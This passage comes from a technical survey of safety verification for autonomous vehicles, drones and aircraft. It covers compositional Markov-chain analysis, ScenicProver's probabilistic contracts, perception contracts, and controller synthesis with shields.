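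Their method also covers loops. Suppose that on each attempt a robot completes a task with probability 0.7, has to start again with probability 0.2 and breaks down with probability 0.1. It eventually completes the task with probability 0.7 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + …) = 0.875. Watson and colleagues consider only sequences with a finite number of stages.

The choices in a Markov decision process increase the number of results that must be stored, because the best way through one stage may depend on what comes next. A fast route to one exit may be worth less than a slow route to another. Watanabe and colleagues therefore keep a list of possible results for each stage and delete only those that are no better than another in any respect. In later work on this approach, *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) deals with these trade-offs, and *Compositional Verification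 of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) deals with events that must recur forever.

On a laptop, the software solved models with about 100 million to a billion states in 6 to 130 seconds. On two other models of similar size, it took 22 and 14 seconds, while PRISM had not finished after 20 minutes. Most of the gain comes from repeated parts, such as identical floors in a building that a robot patrols. When the researchers disguised some of the repetitions, the running time rose in proportion to the number of parts that looked different. Dividing a model too finely can also slow the software down. On a model of packet transmission, it took 1 to 3 seconds with a moderate division but more than 20 minutes with a division into single states, compared with about a minute for PRISM.

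Watanabe and colleagues consider their approach better suited to sequential tasks than to concurrent components, into which Vin and colleagues divide the system. Watson and colleagues object that Watanabe's approach does not address learned components. That is true of the published examples, but a table of perception errors would turn a taxi stretch into an ordinary Markov chain that the method could use.

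Treating the lighting as an open choice would also give an alternative to the acceleration rule. Engineers could work backwards from the end of the route, choosing the more dangerous kind of stretch, bright or dark, for each state at each stage. This would give the exact worst case if the lighting could react to the aircraft's position, and therefore an upper bound for any order of stretches fixed in advance. With two summaries and 15 states, the method takes only a few hundred multiplications per stage and does not require finding a condition that every scenario preserves.

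## Contracts that combine proofs, tests and assumptions

Simulating a task in stages still means simulating the whole vehicle, including parts that may not need to be simulated. A rule that makes a car brake when another car is too close may be a few lines of arithmetic, which engineers can prove correct. A radar may come with a manufacturer's guarantee, but testing may be the only option for the camera and its neural network.

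ScenicProver, which Vin and colleagues first described in November 2025, lets engineers support each component's contract with a different kind of evidence, then computes a probability bound for the whole vehicle. It also offers practical ways to check a component against its contract, which theories such as Hampus and Nyberg's do not specify. A later revision of the paper added a drone study.

The main example is a car with automatic emergency braking. Regulators require that the car never come within a certain distance of the car ahead in at least a certain share of cases, with a certain confidence. The car has three components, each with a contract:

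- The perception system estimates the distance to the car ahead to within 0.1 metres.
- The control system orders full braking whenever the estimated distance is below a danger threshold.
- The actuator, when it receives that order, slows the car by a set amount.

If all three contracts hold, the car keeps its distance.

### What counts as evidence

A *verification procedure* V takes a distribution T over traces and a confidence level c. It returns a number meant as a lower bound on the probability that a trace from T satisfies the contract C. The procedure is *sound* if

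Pr[ V(T, c) ≤ Pr(a trace from T satisfies C) ] ≥ c.

A sound procedure can still be useless, since one that always returns zero never overstates anything.

ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence:

- **Simulation tests.** The software draws scenes from a Scenic program, simulates the vehicle, counts the traces that satisfy the contract and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound. The component can be a black box.
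- **Proofs.** The user supplies a proof that every possible trace satisfies the contract. Lean 4, a program that checks proofs step by step, either accepts it, in which case the bound is 1, or rejects it, in which case the bound is 0.
- **Assumptions.** The user states a probability and a confidence level, and the software treats them as the output of a sound procedure. They may come from a manufacturer's specification or from road tests, or they may hold the place of evidence that the engineers have yet to collect.

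A proof about a component requires an exact meaning for every line of its code. Scenic programs can contain any Python code, so Vin and colleagues defined the meaning of only a small subset of Python in Lean, including arithmetic, minimum, maximum and rounding. This subset is enough for a braking rule but not for a neural network.

The software also writes an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. It is a text tree with the claim about the whole vehicle at the top. Each claim appears with the rule that produced it or with its evidence, which may be a Lean proof, the word "assumed", or a set of simulations with the numbers of runs and failures. A regulator can see which claims rest on assumptions alone.

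### How the bounds combine

A trace satisfies a contract if its assumption fails or its guarantee holds. If a contract assumes dry weather, every trace of a rainy run satisfies it, however wrong the distance estimates are.

The simplest operation on contracts is *refinement*, which replaces a contract with a weaker one. A perception system that is accurate to within 0.1 metres in any weather is also accurate to within 0.2 metres in dry weather. Every trace that satisfies the first contract satisfies the second, so the bound and its confidence carry over unchanged.

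*Composition* joins the contracts of two components into one contract for the pair. One component's guarantee can supply what the other assumes. Suppose the two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂. A trace on which both hold satisfies the joint contract, and the probability of such a trace is

1 − Pr(the first or the second fails) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1.

If two contracts each hold with probability 99%, both hold with probability at least 98%. The probability is exactly 98% if the two kinds of failure never occur in the same run, so multiplying the probabilities, which gives 98.01%, does not produce a safe bound. When failures do coincide, the bound is pessimistic. Ten components at 99% each give a bound of 90%, but if they all fail together, for example because of a storm, the system works 99% of the time.

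Two other operations combine contracts for the same component and use the same formula. *Conjunction* requires the component to satisfy both contracts. *Strong merge* produces a contract that requires both guarantees when both assumptions hold.

The result is valid if both original bounds are valid. Vin and colleagues assume that all verification procedures are independent, so both are valid with probability at least c₁c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the bounds' confidence levels. For example, two bounds at 99.9% confidence give a result at 99.8% confidence.

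That assumption conflicts with the software's ability to use each simulated run as evidence for every contract at once. An unlucky sample could then make several bounds wrong together, or make errors in one bound more likely when another is correct. The union bound, which needs no independence, gives a confidence of c₁ + c₂ − 1, or 99.8% instead of 99.8001%. The reduction is small only at high confidence levels. For ten bounds at 95% each, the guaranteed confidence falls from 60% to 50%.

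If the contracts share simulation runs, engineers can count the runs that satisfy all of them. For example, if the same 20 runs out of 1,000 violate two contracts, the direct count shows a failure rate of 2%, whereas adding the two contracts' failure rates gives 4%. The published studies avoid the problem because each analysis has only one set of simulations.

### Counting proved cases without simulating them

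ScenicProver's new operation, *weak merge*, joins two contracts for the same component that cover different conditions, such as C₁ for dry weather and C₂ for wet weather. The merged contract assumes that at least one of their assumptions holds and guarantees that at least one of their guarantees holds. Strong merge would be no use here because it would assume that the weather is both dry and wet.

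Let a be the probability that the assumption of C₁ holds. If C₁ holds with probability at least p₁ in those cases, and C₂ with probability at least p₂ in all others, the merged contract holds with probability at least

a·p₁ + (1 − a)·p₂.

The condition "in those cases" is needed because a wet run with a wrong distance estimate automatically satisfies the dry-weather contract. Counting every run that satisfies either contract would therefore count this failure as a success. The first version of the paper had this error in one step of its proof. The revised proof counts C₁ only when its assumption holds, and the formula did not change.

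Weak merge requires fewer simulations when C₁ has a proof. For each sampled scene, the software checks whether the assumption of C₁ holds. If it does, the software records a pass without simulating the scene. Otherwise, it simulates the run and tests C₂. It then computes one Clopper–Pearson bound from all the scenes, including those it didn't simulate.

The software has to decide from the opening scene which contract applies. It can easily check the weather at that point, but it can check an assumption such as "the car stays in its lane" only after the run. This is not a problem if both contracts share the assumption. Suppose the scene starts dry. If the car stays in its lane, the proof shows that the guarantee holds. If the car leaves its lane, neither contract's assumptions hold, and the run satisfies the merged contract automatically.

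### The emergency-braking study

In the first case study, a car with three distance sensors follows another car on a simulated highway. The radar sometimes overestimates the distance, more often when the car ahead is narrow. The laser sometimes underestimates the distance in rain or snow. The camera reports the true distance plus a small random error. A filter outputs the median of the three values.

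Vin and colleagues assume that the manufacturers guarantee the radar to within 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser to within 0.1 metres if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the radar and laser values are accurate. The median of three numbers always lies within the range of any two of them, so the median of the radar, laser and camera values is also accurate, whatever the camera reports. A Lean proof covers these scenes, about 35% of the total, and simulation covers the rest.

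The remaining evidence combines Lean proofs with assumptions. The proofs establish that the control system brakes when it should, and that the component contracts together keep the gap above 5 metres. Vin and colleagues assume that the speedometer is exact and that the actuator meets its contract with probability at least 99%, at 99.9% confidence.

They compare this analysis with one that simulates the perception system in every scene. Each had eight hours of computing time. The counts below leave out the runs that Scenic rejected:

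| | All scenes simulated | Proved scenes counted as passes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs counted | 3,594 | 5,519 |
| Runs simulated | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Perception failures | 220 (6.1%) | 197 (3.6%) |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The composition formula accounts for the last row, because 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%. The confidence is 99.8% in both columns.

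The whole-car contract also assumes that both cars' speeds stay within set limits and that the car ahead never brakes harder than the car behind can. A run that violates an assumption satisfies the contract automatically, so the 94.59% figure does not cover cases where the car ahead hits a truck and stops almost instantly. The actuator contract says that full braking either stops the car or reduces its speed by exactly 0.9 units per time step. No real car brakes this precisely, so a usable contract would state a range.

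### Where the braking gain comes from

The baseline's assurance case has the same structure as the other analysis, although Vin and colleagues describe the baseline as testing the system "as a monolith". Both use the same proof for the controller and the same assumption about the actuator, and the baseline tests only whether the distance estimates are accurate. Comparing the two therefore does not show how much better the method is than simulating the whole car and watching the gap.

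Such a test could well give a higher bound than either analysis. A run counts as a perception failure if the distance estimate is ever off by more than 0.1 metres, even if the car still brakes in time. If the gap had stayed above 5 metres in all 3,594 runs, the lower bound would have been 99.8% at the same confidence.

The comparison has a second problem. If the assumed sensor guarantees hold in the simulator, perception cannot fail in the scenes that the proof covers, and the baseline should have had the same overall failure rate as the other analysis, 3.6%, or about 128 failures. It had 220, far too many to be due to chance. About 7.5% of the baseline's runs in covered scenes must have failed, a higher rate than in the uncovered scenes. Either the simulated radar or laser violates its assumed guarantee, or the two analyses differed in some other way.

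Most of the improvement comes from this difference. If the failure rate had stayed at 6.1%, increasing the number of runs from 3,594 to 5,519 would have raised the bound for the car from 91.55% to only about 91.8%. Vin and colleagues also report that their method gives a better bound after 15 minutes (93.27%) than the baseline after eight hours. But with a failure rate of 6.1%, the baseline's bound would level off at about 92.9% however long it ran.

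If the simulated sensors violate their guarantees, 94.59% is not a valid bound for the simulated car, though it could still hold for a car whose sensors meet their specifications. Engineers could detect such a mismatch with little computation by simulating a small sample of the covered scenes anyway. At a failure rate of 7.5%, 100 runs would almost certainly include a failure.

### The drone study

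The second case study has a clearer baseline. An inspection drone flies near a wall and a floor and must stay more than 1 metre from both. It estimates its position by satellite navigation and by *visual-inertial odometry*, which tracks movement with a camera and motion sensors. As a precaution, it uses whichever estimate puts it closer to the surface.

The controller limits the drone's approach speed towards a surface, in metres per second, to the estimated clearance in metres minus 3.2. At an estimated 4.2 metres from the wall, the drone may approach at up to 1 m/s, and at 3.2 metres it has to stop. Farther away, the limits are 2 m/s towards the wall and 1.5 m/s towards the floor. The contract also requires the drone to make progress when it has enough room, so a drone that just hovers does not pass.

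Vin and colleagues assume that satellite navigation is accurate to within 0.3 metres when reception is good, and visual-inertial odometry to within 0.3 metres in horizontal winds of up to 6 m/s. They also assume that the drone follows its commands closely enough in crosswinds of up to 5 m/s and vertical winds of up to 2 m/s. When all these conditions hold, Lean proofs show that the drone meets its contract. This covers 53% of the scenes. In the others, the software simulates the whole drone. The baseline simulates the whole drone in every scene:

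| | All scenes simulated | Proved scenes counted as passes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs counted | 1,752 | 3,718 |
| Runs simulated | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Failures | 0 | 0 |
| Lower bound | 99.61% | 99.81% |

Both analyses took eight hours, and both bounds have 99.9% confidence. The composition formula does not loosen the method's bound here, because every component contract in the proved part holds with certainty, at least by assumption.

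A larger sample would have given the same gain. Only 47% of the scenes need simulation, so the same computing time covers 1/0.47 = 2.1 times as many scenes. If the baseline had run for 17 hours instead of eight, it would have completed about 3,730 runs, and with no failures its bound would also have been 99.81%.

Halving the work helps, but very rare failures are still hard to rule out. Engineers would need to simulate about 3.2 million runs, down from 6.9 million, to show with 99.9% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in a million. Cutting the number of runs tenfold would require proofs for 90% of the scenes, and the conditions not covered by proofs are the harder ones, with poor reception or strong wind.

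### Proofs by hand and by machine

People wrote the braking study's proofs by hand over a long period, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote the drone study's proofs in minutes. Lean checked both sets.

The contract language made hand-written proofs necessary. *LeanLTL*, by Vin, Miller and Fremont, describes the Lean library behind it, which combines arithmetic with terms such as "always", "next" and "eventually". Ordinary temporal logic treats "the distance is below 100" as an indivisible statement, so it cannot prove that a distance that falls by at least 1 at every step until it reaches zero must eventually be below 100. Adding arithmetic makes such proofs possible, but once statements include products and powers of variables, no algorithm can settle every question.

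One of their short examples concerns a whole number that starts at 5 and is squared at every step. They prove by induction that it never falls below 5, since it starts at 5 and the square of any number that is at least 5 is also at least 5. Lean automates most of the proof, which takes only a few lines. Some of the braking proofs needed more than 700 lines, according to Vin and colleagues' slides for the same work.

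Results from other projects suggest that the drone proofs may have been a favourable case. In February, *VeriSoftBench* (2026) tested AI systems on 500 Lean proofs from software verification projects. Systems tuned for mathematics did poorly, and all systems had more trouble when a proof depended on long chains of definitions elsewhere in the project. The drone's components, by contrast, are short and use one small library. AI systems have improved so much at proofs since February that the benchmark results are already dated.

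Lean rejects invalid proof steps whether a person or a machine wrote them, so engineers do not have to trust a proof's author. They still have to read the contracts, because Lean cannot detect that a radar is less accurate than assumed or that a gap of 5 metres is too small. As proofs become faster to write, choosing contracts and assumptions therefore becomes a larger share of the work.

### The sensors in these studies

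Neither study tests a trained perception network. The simulated camera in the braking study adds random noise to the true distance and never processes an image. The drone's position sensors are also simple error models; for example, poor satellite reception causes errors of up to 1.5 metres. ScenicProver can run realistic sensors from any compatible simulator, but these results do not show how well the method works with them.

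Replacing the camera model with a real network would not affect the proof for the covered braking scenes, because that proof relies only on the radar and the laser. In the other scenes, the network's errors would matter, and the simulator would have to render images for it. Rendering would probably slow each run, so eight hours would yield fewer runs and a weaker bound. Engineers could not easily extend the proof to more scenes, because the network has no specification to start from.

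### When other parts need retesting

According to Vin and colleagues, an advantage of compositional analysis is that engineers have to retest or reprove only the components that have changed. This is true of proofs, because they hold for every possible trace, but it is not generally true of tests.

The composition rule requires both bounds to refer to the same distribution T, which comes from simulating the whole vehicle. A new controller changes that distribution, so the old perception bound may no longer apply, as with the black-box device in the shutdown example.

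Suppose a camera network breaks its accuracy contract in 2% of runs where the car stays more than 10 metres behind the one ahead, and in 20% of runs where it gets closer. With the old controller, the car gets closer in 5% of runs, so the contract fails in 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9% of runs. With a new controller, the car gets closer in half of runs, and the failure rate rises to 11%. An assurance case that reused the old test would overstate the car's safety, although each piece of evidence was correct when the engineers collected it.

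This problem is less visible in the braking study because its sensor errors depend mainly on the weather and the width of the car ahead, neither of which a controller can influence. But a controller that made runs longer would give the errors more chances to exceed the 0.1-metre limit.

When engineers retrain the network and change nothing else in the car, they have to repeat the perception tests, but the proofs about the controller remain valid. They may also need to recheck the assumed 99% for the actuator, because a new network can change how often the car brakes hard and on what kind of road.

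*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* avoids the retesting problem by writing the distribution into the contract. A manufacturer could tell a supplier how often it will rain and ask for a sensor that works in 90% of runs under those conditions. The contract can specify distributions only for inputs that no component controls, such as the weather. The guarantee must hold for every possible value of the other inputs, so replacing another component cannot invalidate it. Each component's random inputs must also be independent of the others', so the probabilities multiply. Two components that each work in 90% of runs give a combined guarantee of 81%, slightly better than the 80% from ScenicProver's formula.

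The restriction is severe for a camera because the distance to the car ahead depends on the controller, so the contract could not assign that distance a distribution. The network would have to meet its accuracy requirement at every distance that any controller might produce.

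## Worst-case conditions on perception

A perception network does not need to be equally accurate at every distance. When the car ahead is 100 metres away, an error of several metres in the estimated distance makes no difference to the braking. Engineers can analyse the controller and the vehicle to find which perception errors the system tolerates in each state, then test whether the network's errors stay within those limits. The analysis uses no probabilities, so its conclusions hold however often errors within the limits occur and however they cluster.

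In their 2018 proposal, Păsăreanu and colleagues started by proving properties of the network. For the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, they found 125 small regions of the input space in which they could prove that the network always gives the same advice. They left open how these properties would establish the safety of a whole system.

### The weakest assumption

The method in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* begins with the controller and the aircraft. It computes the *weakest assumption*, the largest set of report sequences that keeps the aircraft safe:

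1. Model the controller and the aircraft as a finite automaton, and let the network report anything at any time.
2. Mark every state in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far as an error.
3. Work backwards, marking each state that leads to an error whatever the network reports next.
4. Remove the true positions from the model, because a monitor on the aircraft cannot observe them. One sequence of reports may now fit several true states. If any of them is an error, the sequence counts as unsafe.
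5. Delete the error states. The remaining automaton accepts only safe sequences.

The smallest TaxiNet example has three position bands (left, centre and right, divided 2.7 metres either side of the line) and the usual three headings. The nine possible reports lead to only three commands:

| Command | Reports that produce it |
|---|---|
| go straight | centre, straight; left, pointing right; right, pointing left |
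| turn right | left, straight; left, pointing left; centre, pointing left |
| turn left | right, straight; right, pointing right; centre, pointing right |

Here is a run in which every report is wrong:

| Step | True state | Report | Command | Next true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | centre, straight | centre, pointing left | turn right | right, pointing right |
| 2 | right, pointing right | right, straight | turn left | right, straight |
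| 3 | right, straight | centre, straight | go straight | right, straight |
| 4 | right, straight | centre, pointing left | turn right | off the taxiway |

The automaton accepts the first three reports and rejects the fourth. The first and fourth reports are identical, so a monitor that checked each report separately could not accept one and reject the other. If the automaton runs as a monitor on the aircraft, it can stop the system before the last command takes effect. A shield, by contrast, checks the controller's commands.

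The automaton has seven states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 position bands, the automaton has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the automaton takes 82 seconds to compute. All the published automaton sizes equal 3n − 2 for n bands, which is the number of true states the aircraft can reach in the model. The monitor is small because it only tracks where the aircraft is. The starting state is known and each command moves the modelled aircraft in exactly one way, so the position can be calculated from the commands without a camera.

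The monitor's main weakness is that it can lose track of the aircraft's true position, for example when a gust pushes the aircraft sideways. Engineers can include such disturbances or an uncertain starting state in the model, but the monitor then becomes stricter, and there may be no safe sequences of reports left. For example, an aircraft on the right pointing right must turn left, and one on the left pointing left must turn right. If the aircraft could start in either state, no first report would be safe for both.

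The researchers used PRISM to confirm that the monitored model never reaches an error state. They also found that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as runs get longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. With the error rates in their published code, and errors independent between frames, the monitor stops 22% of runs within four steps and 49% within ten. In this model, every run it stops would otherwise have failed at that step. The monitor therefore turns each failure into an abort, which helps only if a pilot or another system can take over.

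### Test specifications for single images

If the true positions stay in the model, the same analysis gives a rule for which reports are safe in each true state. An aircraft on the right pointing right must turn left, so the network may give any of the three reports that produce a left turn. Six of the nine reports are safe if the aircraft is on the right pointing straight ahead, and all nine are safe if it is centred and pointing straight ahead. A network that always follows these rules keeps the modelled aircraft safe, and engineers can check the rules on individual labelled images in any order.

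Accuracy alone does not show how often a network breaks the rules. If position and heading errors are independent, the published error rates imply that TaxiNet gets both bands right on 31% of images of an aircraft on the right pointing right, and on the same share of images of an aircraft on the left pointing left. But it breaks the rule on 26% of images in the first case and only 3% in the second, so efforts to improve the network should focus on the first case. The researchers suggest training networks directly on such rules, which would avoid penalizing harmless mistakes, but they have not tested this. Their industry partner uses the rules to help write requirements for the network.

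### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption is the same for every network, so it contains no information about the errors that a particular network makes. A *perception contract* takes these into account. For each true state, it gives a set of permitted estimates that meets two conditions:

- *Correctness:* the system stays safe if every estimate is in the permitted set.
- *Conformance:* the network's estimates really are in the permitted set.

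Engineers can prove the first condition from the equations of motion and the controller's code, but they can only test the second, because the possible images have no specification. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, by Hsieh, Li and colleagues, presents an early version of the idea. It builds approximations of the perception system from the safety requirement, data and an analysis of the code that uses the system's estimates.

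In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) learn contracts from labelled images. Their method needs an *invariant*, a condition that the system never breaks when perception is perfect. A learning algorithm builds a decision tree that accepts all the safe estimates seen so far. A solver then searches for an estimate that the tree accepts but that would make the controller break the invariant. If the solver finds one, the algorithm adds it as a counterexample and builds a new tree.

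Their two systems are a farm robot that drives between rows of crops and an electric car that has to stay in a lane 4 metres wide. The first invariant for the car required it to keep moving closer to the ideal position and heading. This failed near the centre line, where a tiny perception error can put the car's estimated position on the wrong side of the line and make it steer away. The researchers therefore dropped the requirement when the car is already close to the ideal.

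The contracts can be intricate. The contract for one region of the lane accepts an estimate if the heading error is below 0.132 radians (7.6°) and the sum of the position error in metres and the heading error in radians is below 0.163. It accepts a sum of up to 0.415 if a certain combination of the true position, true heading and estimated heading is at least 0.859. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand. Some contracts also lack a complete proof, because the researchers accepted a contract when the solver returned only false counterexamples.

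### Landing an aircraft and racing a drone

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) also search for the conditions under which a contract can hold. Their main example is a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land, starting 2.3 kilometres away. A network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that get smaller towards the runway.

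For each true state, the contract permits all estimates within some radius of a central value. The software fits the centre and radius to data so as to include a chosen share of the estimates. Reachability analysis then shows whether permitted estimates could take the aircraft outside the boxes. If they could, the software divides the starting region, removes lighting conditions that cause large errors, and fits a new contract.

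After 12 rounds, the software had a set of lighting conditions for which the proof succeeded. The set excluded most conditions with very dim or very bright ambient light, as well as some with nearly normal light and a sun angle that produced glare on the runway. It still included some dim conditions because the sun made up for the weak ambient light.

The second example is a drone that flies through a series of gates in varying fog and light:

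| | Landing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Target share of estimates within the contract | 90% | 70% |
| Share in the data used to build the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Share in simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs in the accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Safe runs in the rejected conditions | 2 of 10 | 1 of 20 |

The method clearly separated good conditions from bad ones. But the proof requires every estimate in a run to be within the contract. The 30 landings produced about 30,000 estimates, and roughly 400 of these were outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. Unless those 400 were concentrated in a few landings, the proof applied to almost none of the landings. All 30 landings were safe, although one run left the set of states that the analysis had computed. This is direct evidence of safety, but on its own it shows with 95% confidence only that the failure probability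 is at most 9.5%.

The shares in the table are also slightly less certain than Li and colleagues state. They use Hoeffding's inequality, by which, with confidence 1 − δ, the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where p̂ is the share observed in n samples. For 40,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the margin is 0.9 percentage points. The inequality assumes that the contract was fixed before anyone collected the samples, but here the software fitted the contract to the same samples. A separate test set would solve this problem.

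Other researchers have applied perception contracts to drones that fly in formation. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) extend these contracts from safety to stability, which requires the aircraft to converge on its planned path. They use Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports to look for suitable light and snow conditions.

### Proving a racing car safe on any track

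Worst-case conditions can also connect the stages of a task. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, prove that a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car never hits a wall on any track made from five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. Each kind has an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, headings and speeds. The proof has two parts:

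- From every state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall.
- Every state in an exit region is also in the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

A car that starts in an entry region therefore completes the first segment, enters the second correctly, and continues this way through any number of segments. The probabilistic analysis of a similar car had to carry a distribution over states from one segment to the next, but here it is enough to know that the car is somewhere in the entry region.

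The car steers using 21 laser distance readings. One network identifies the type of segment, and other networks steer. The first network sometimes mistakes a distant turn for a straight, so the researchers analysed all the networks together and proved that the car stays safe despite these mistakes.

Software finds the regions by simulation. It enlarges an exit region when a simulated car finishes outside it, and rejects an entry region that contains a state from which a car crashed. The resulting entry region is 8 centimetres wide and allows headings within a range of about a third of a degree. For the proof, the researchers enlarged it slightly and divided it into 1,000 pieces for each of the four kinds of turn. Verifying a piece took an average of 5.8 to 12.2 hours, depending on the turn. The total was about 36,500 hours, run in parallel on an 80-core machine. Straights can have any length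 above a minimum, so they needed a separate proof that the car keeps returning to a safe set of states as it moves forward.

Dividing the task also made training easier. Ivanov and colleagues tried to train a single network to drive a whole track, but even their largest version never completed a lap.

The proof is possible because the sensor model is simple. Each laser ray returns the exact distance to the nearest wall, up to 5 metres, so a geometric formula gives the readings from the car's position. No such formula exists for a camera image. The guarantee no longer holds if a bump pushes the car out of the narrow region that the proof covers.

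### When a condition fails

None of these proofs covers what happens after a network violates its contract. A single violation might cause a crash or have no effect. The landing study shows that many violations can be harmless, but a proof that assumes perfect compliance cannot be used to identify which ones.

Supporters of contracts can reply that the conditions still show where errors matter, as they do for right-pointing aircraft in the TaxiNet example, and that a system can monitor the conditions during operation. Such monitoring is difficult because checking a perception contract requires the true state, which the system is trying to estimate. Astorga and colleagues therefore propose monitoring in places with extra sensors that measure the vehicle's position.

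Another solution is to apply the contract in reverse, using the estimate to bound the true value. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes how to learn the range of possible errors for each estimate. Suppose the network estimates that the car ahead is 20 metres away, and the contract allows errors of up to 3 metres. The true distance is then between 17 and 23 metres, so a cautious car brakes as if it were 17.

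*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tests this approach on a simulated car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. The researchers combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but only in the nine with clear skies when it used neural perception. The researchers then trained a second network to produce a set of possible true states for each estimate, and had the controller act on the most dangerous state in the set. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and increased the average completion time by only 2.8%.

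In the other 12 scenarios, the true state recorded in the logs was sometimes outside the set. This also happened for 8.8% of the test data. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same controller, while another controller had none, so the effect of a violation probably depends heavily on the controller.

Acting on the most dangerous state also requires that a command that is safe for that state is safe for all the others. This is reasonable for braking, since braking hard enough to avoid a car 17 metres away will also avoid one 23 metres away. It can fail for steering. If the autonomous car might be near either edge of the lane, steering away from one edge could take it over the other.

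The car also cannot detect when the true state is outside the set, because it has only the network's estimate. Engineers would need to know how often this happens over a whole run to calculate a failure probability, but the 8.8% figure applies to single estimates.

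## Controller synthesis with and without probabilities

Most of the methods so far analyse a controller that engineers have already written or trained. Controller synthesis instead takes a model and a requirement and computes a controller that is certain to meet the requirement in that model. The classical version uses no probabilities and treats the problem as a game against the environment, which stands for everything the controller does not determine, such as the weather, other drivers and sensor errors. The controller wins if it meets the requirement against every sequence of moves that the assumptions about the environment allow.

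### Computing the winning states

In a simple example, a car approaches a wall. Its state consists of its distance from the wall, in cells, and its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step. In each step, the environment first makes the road dry or slippery. The controller detects the road condition and changes the speed by at most one. The car then moves as many cells as its new speed, plus one more if the road is slippery and the new speed is above 0. The car must never reach the wall.

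A *winning state* is one from which the controller can avoid the wall forever, whatever the environment does. The computation starts with every state in which the car has not reached the wall. It then repeatedly removes the states from which the environment can force the car out of the remaining set in one step:

1. At speed 2, the controller can do no better than brake to speed 1, which takes the car up to 2 cells forward. Distances of 1 and 2 cells are therefore lost. At speed 3, braking takes the car up to 3 cells forward, so distances of 1 to 3 cells are lost.
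2. From speed 3 and a distance of 4 or 5 cells, the car may end up at speed 2 with only 1 or 2 cells left. Those states are already lost, so these are too.
3. Another round removes nothing, so the computation stops.

The result is called a *fixed point* because further rounds do not change it. The car needs at least 1 cell at speed 0 or 1, 3 cells at speed 2 and 6 cells at speed 3. Any rule that keeps the car within these limits is a correct controller. If the car starts outside them, no controller can guarantee its safety.

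### GR(1) specifications

A car can avoid the wall by never moving, so a useful specification also has to include goals. One popular format is *GR(1)*, short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. It combines rules about single steps with a condition that if each of m assumptions about the environment holds infinitely often, the system achieves each of n goals infinitely often. For a delivery robot, the condition might be that if every corridor keeps becoming free, the robot keeps returning to every delivery point.

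The computation now needs three nested fixed points. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) explains them through the moves available to a winning controller. The controller can achieve its current goal and turn to the next one, move closer to the current goal, or wait, possibly forever, for an assumption that does not yet hold.

*Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) shows that the number of operations in GR(1) synthesis is proportional to m × n × N², where N is the number of states and each operation handles a whole set of states. For linear temporal logic, the standard language for requirements with terms such as "always" and "eventually", synthesis can take time doubly exponential in the length of the requirement. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) attributes the adoption of GR(1) in several tools to its efficiency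 and to a language expressive enough for realistic specifications.

But N doubles with every yes-or-no variable in the model. Bloem and colleagues synthesised circuits that decide which of several devices may use a shared data connection. Synthesis took a few seconds for 2 devices, about an hour and a half for 10 and 21 hours for 12. The circuit for 10 devices was about a hundred times larger than a handwritten one, whose size barely depended on the number of devices.

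A synthesised controller can behave badly when an assumption fails. In the construction by Bloem and colleagues, the controller's output is arbitrary in any step where the environment makes a forbidden move. If the car in the example slid two extra cells, its controller could accelerate in that step even if there was still room to stop.

The controller can also win by making an assumption false. Suppose the specification assumes that a robot's camera gets a clear view infinitely often. A robot that parks with its camera against a wall violates this assumption and so satisfies the specification without delivering anything. Engineers need assumptions that the controller cannot influence, or extra rules against such behaviour.

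### Shields

A *shield* uses the winning states to supervise a controller from another source, such as a neural network trained by trial and error. It checks each action the network outputs and replaces any that could take the system out of the winning states. Suppose the car is 5 cells from the wall at speed 1, and the network's output is to accelerate. On a dry road, this would leave the car 3 cells away at speed 2, which is safe, but on a slippery road it would leave only 2 cells, so the shield makes the car keep its speed or brake.

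*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) notes that a shield does not depend on the network's inner workings. It does need a model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. In most of that paper's experiments, the shield also improved the network's learning. A shield's rules can cover several steps. For example, one rule in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) forbids choosing a given action three times in a row. The proved braking rule in the ScenicProver study plays a similar role, although people wrote it by hand.

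A shield protects against a network that chooses bad actions. But if a perception network reports the wrong state, an ordinary shield checks the action against that state and may approve a dangerous action.

### Three looks at an obstacle

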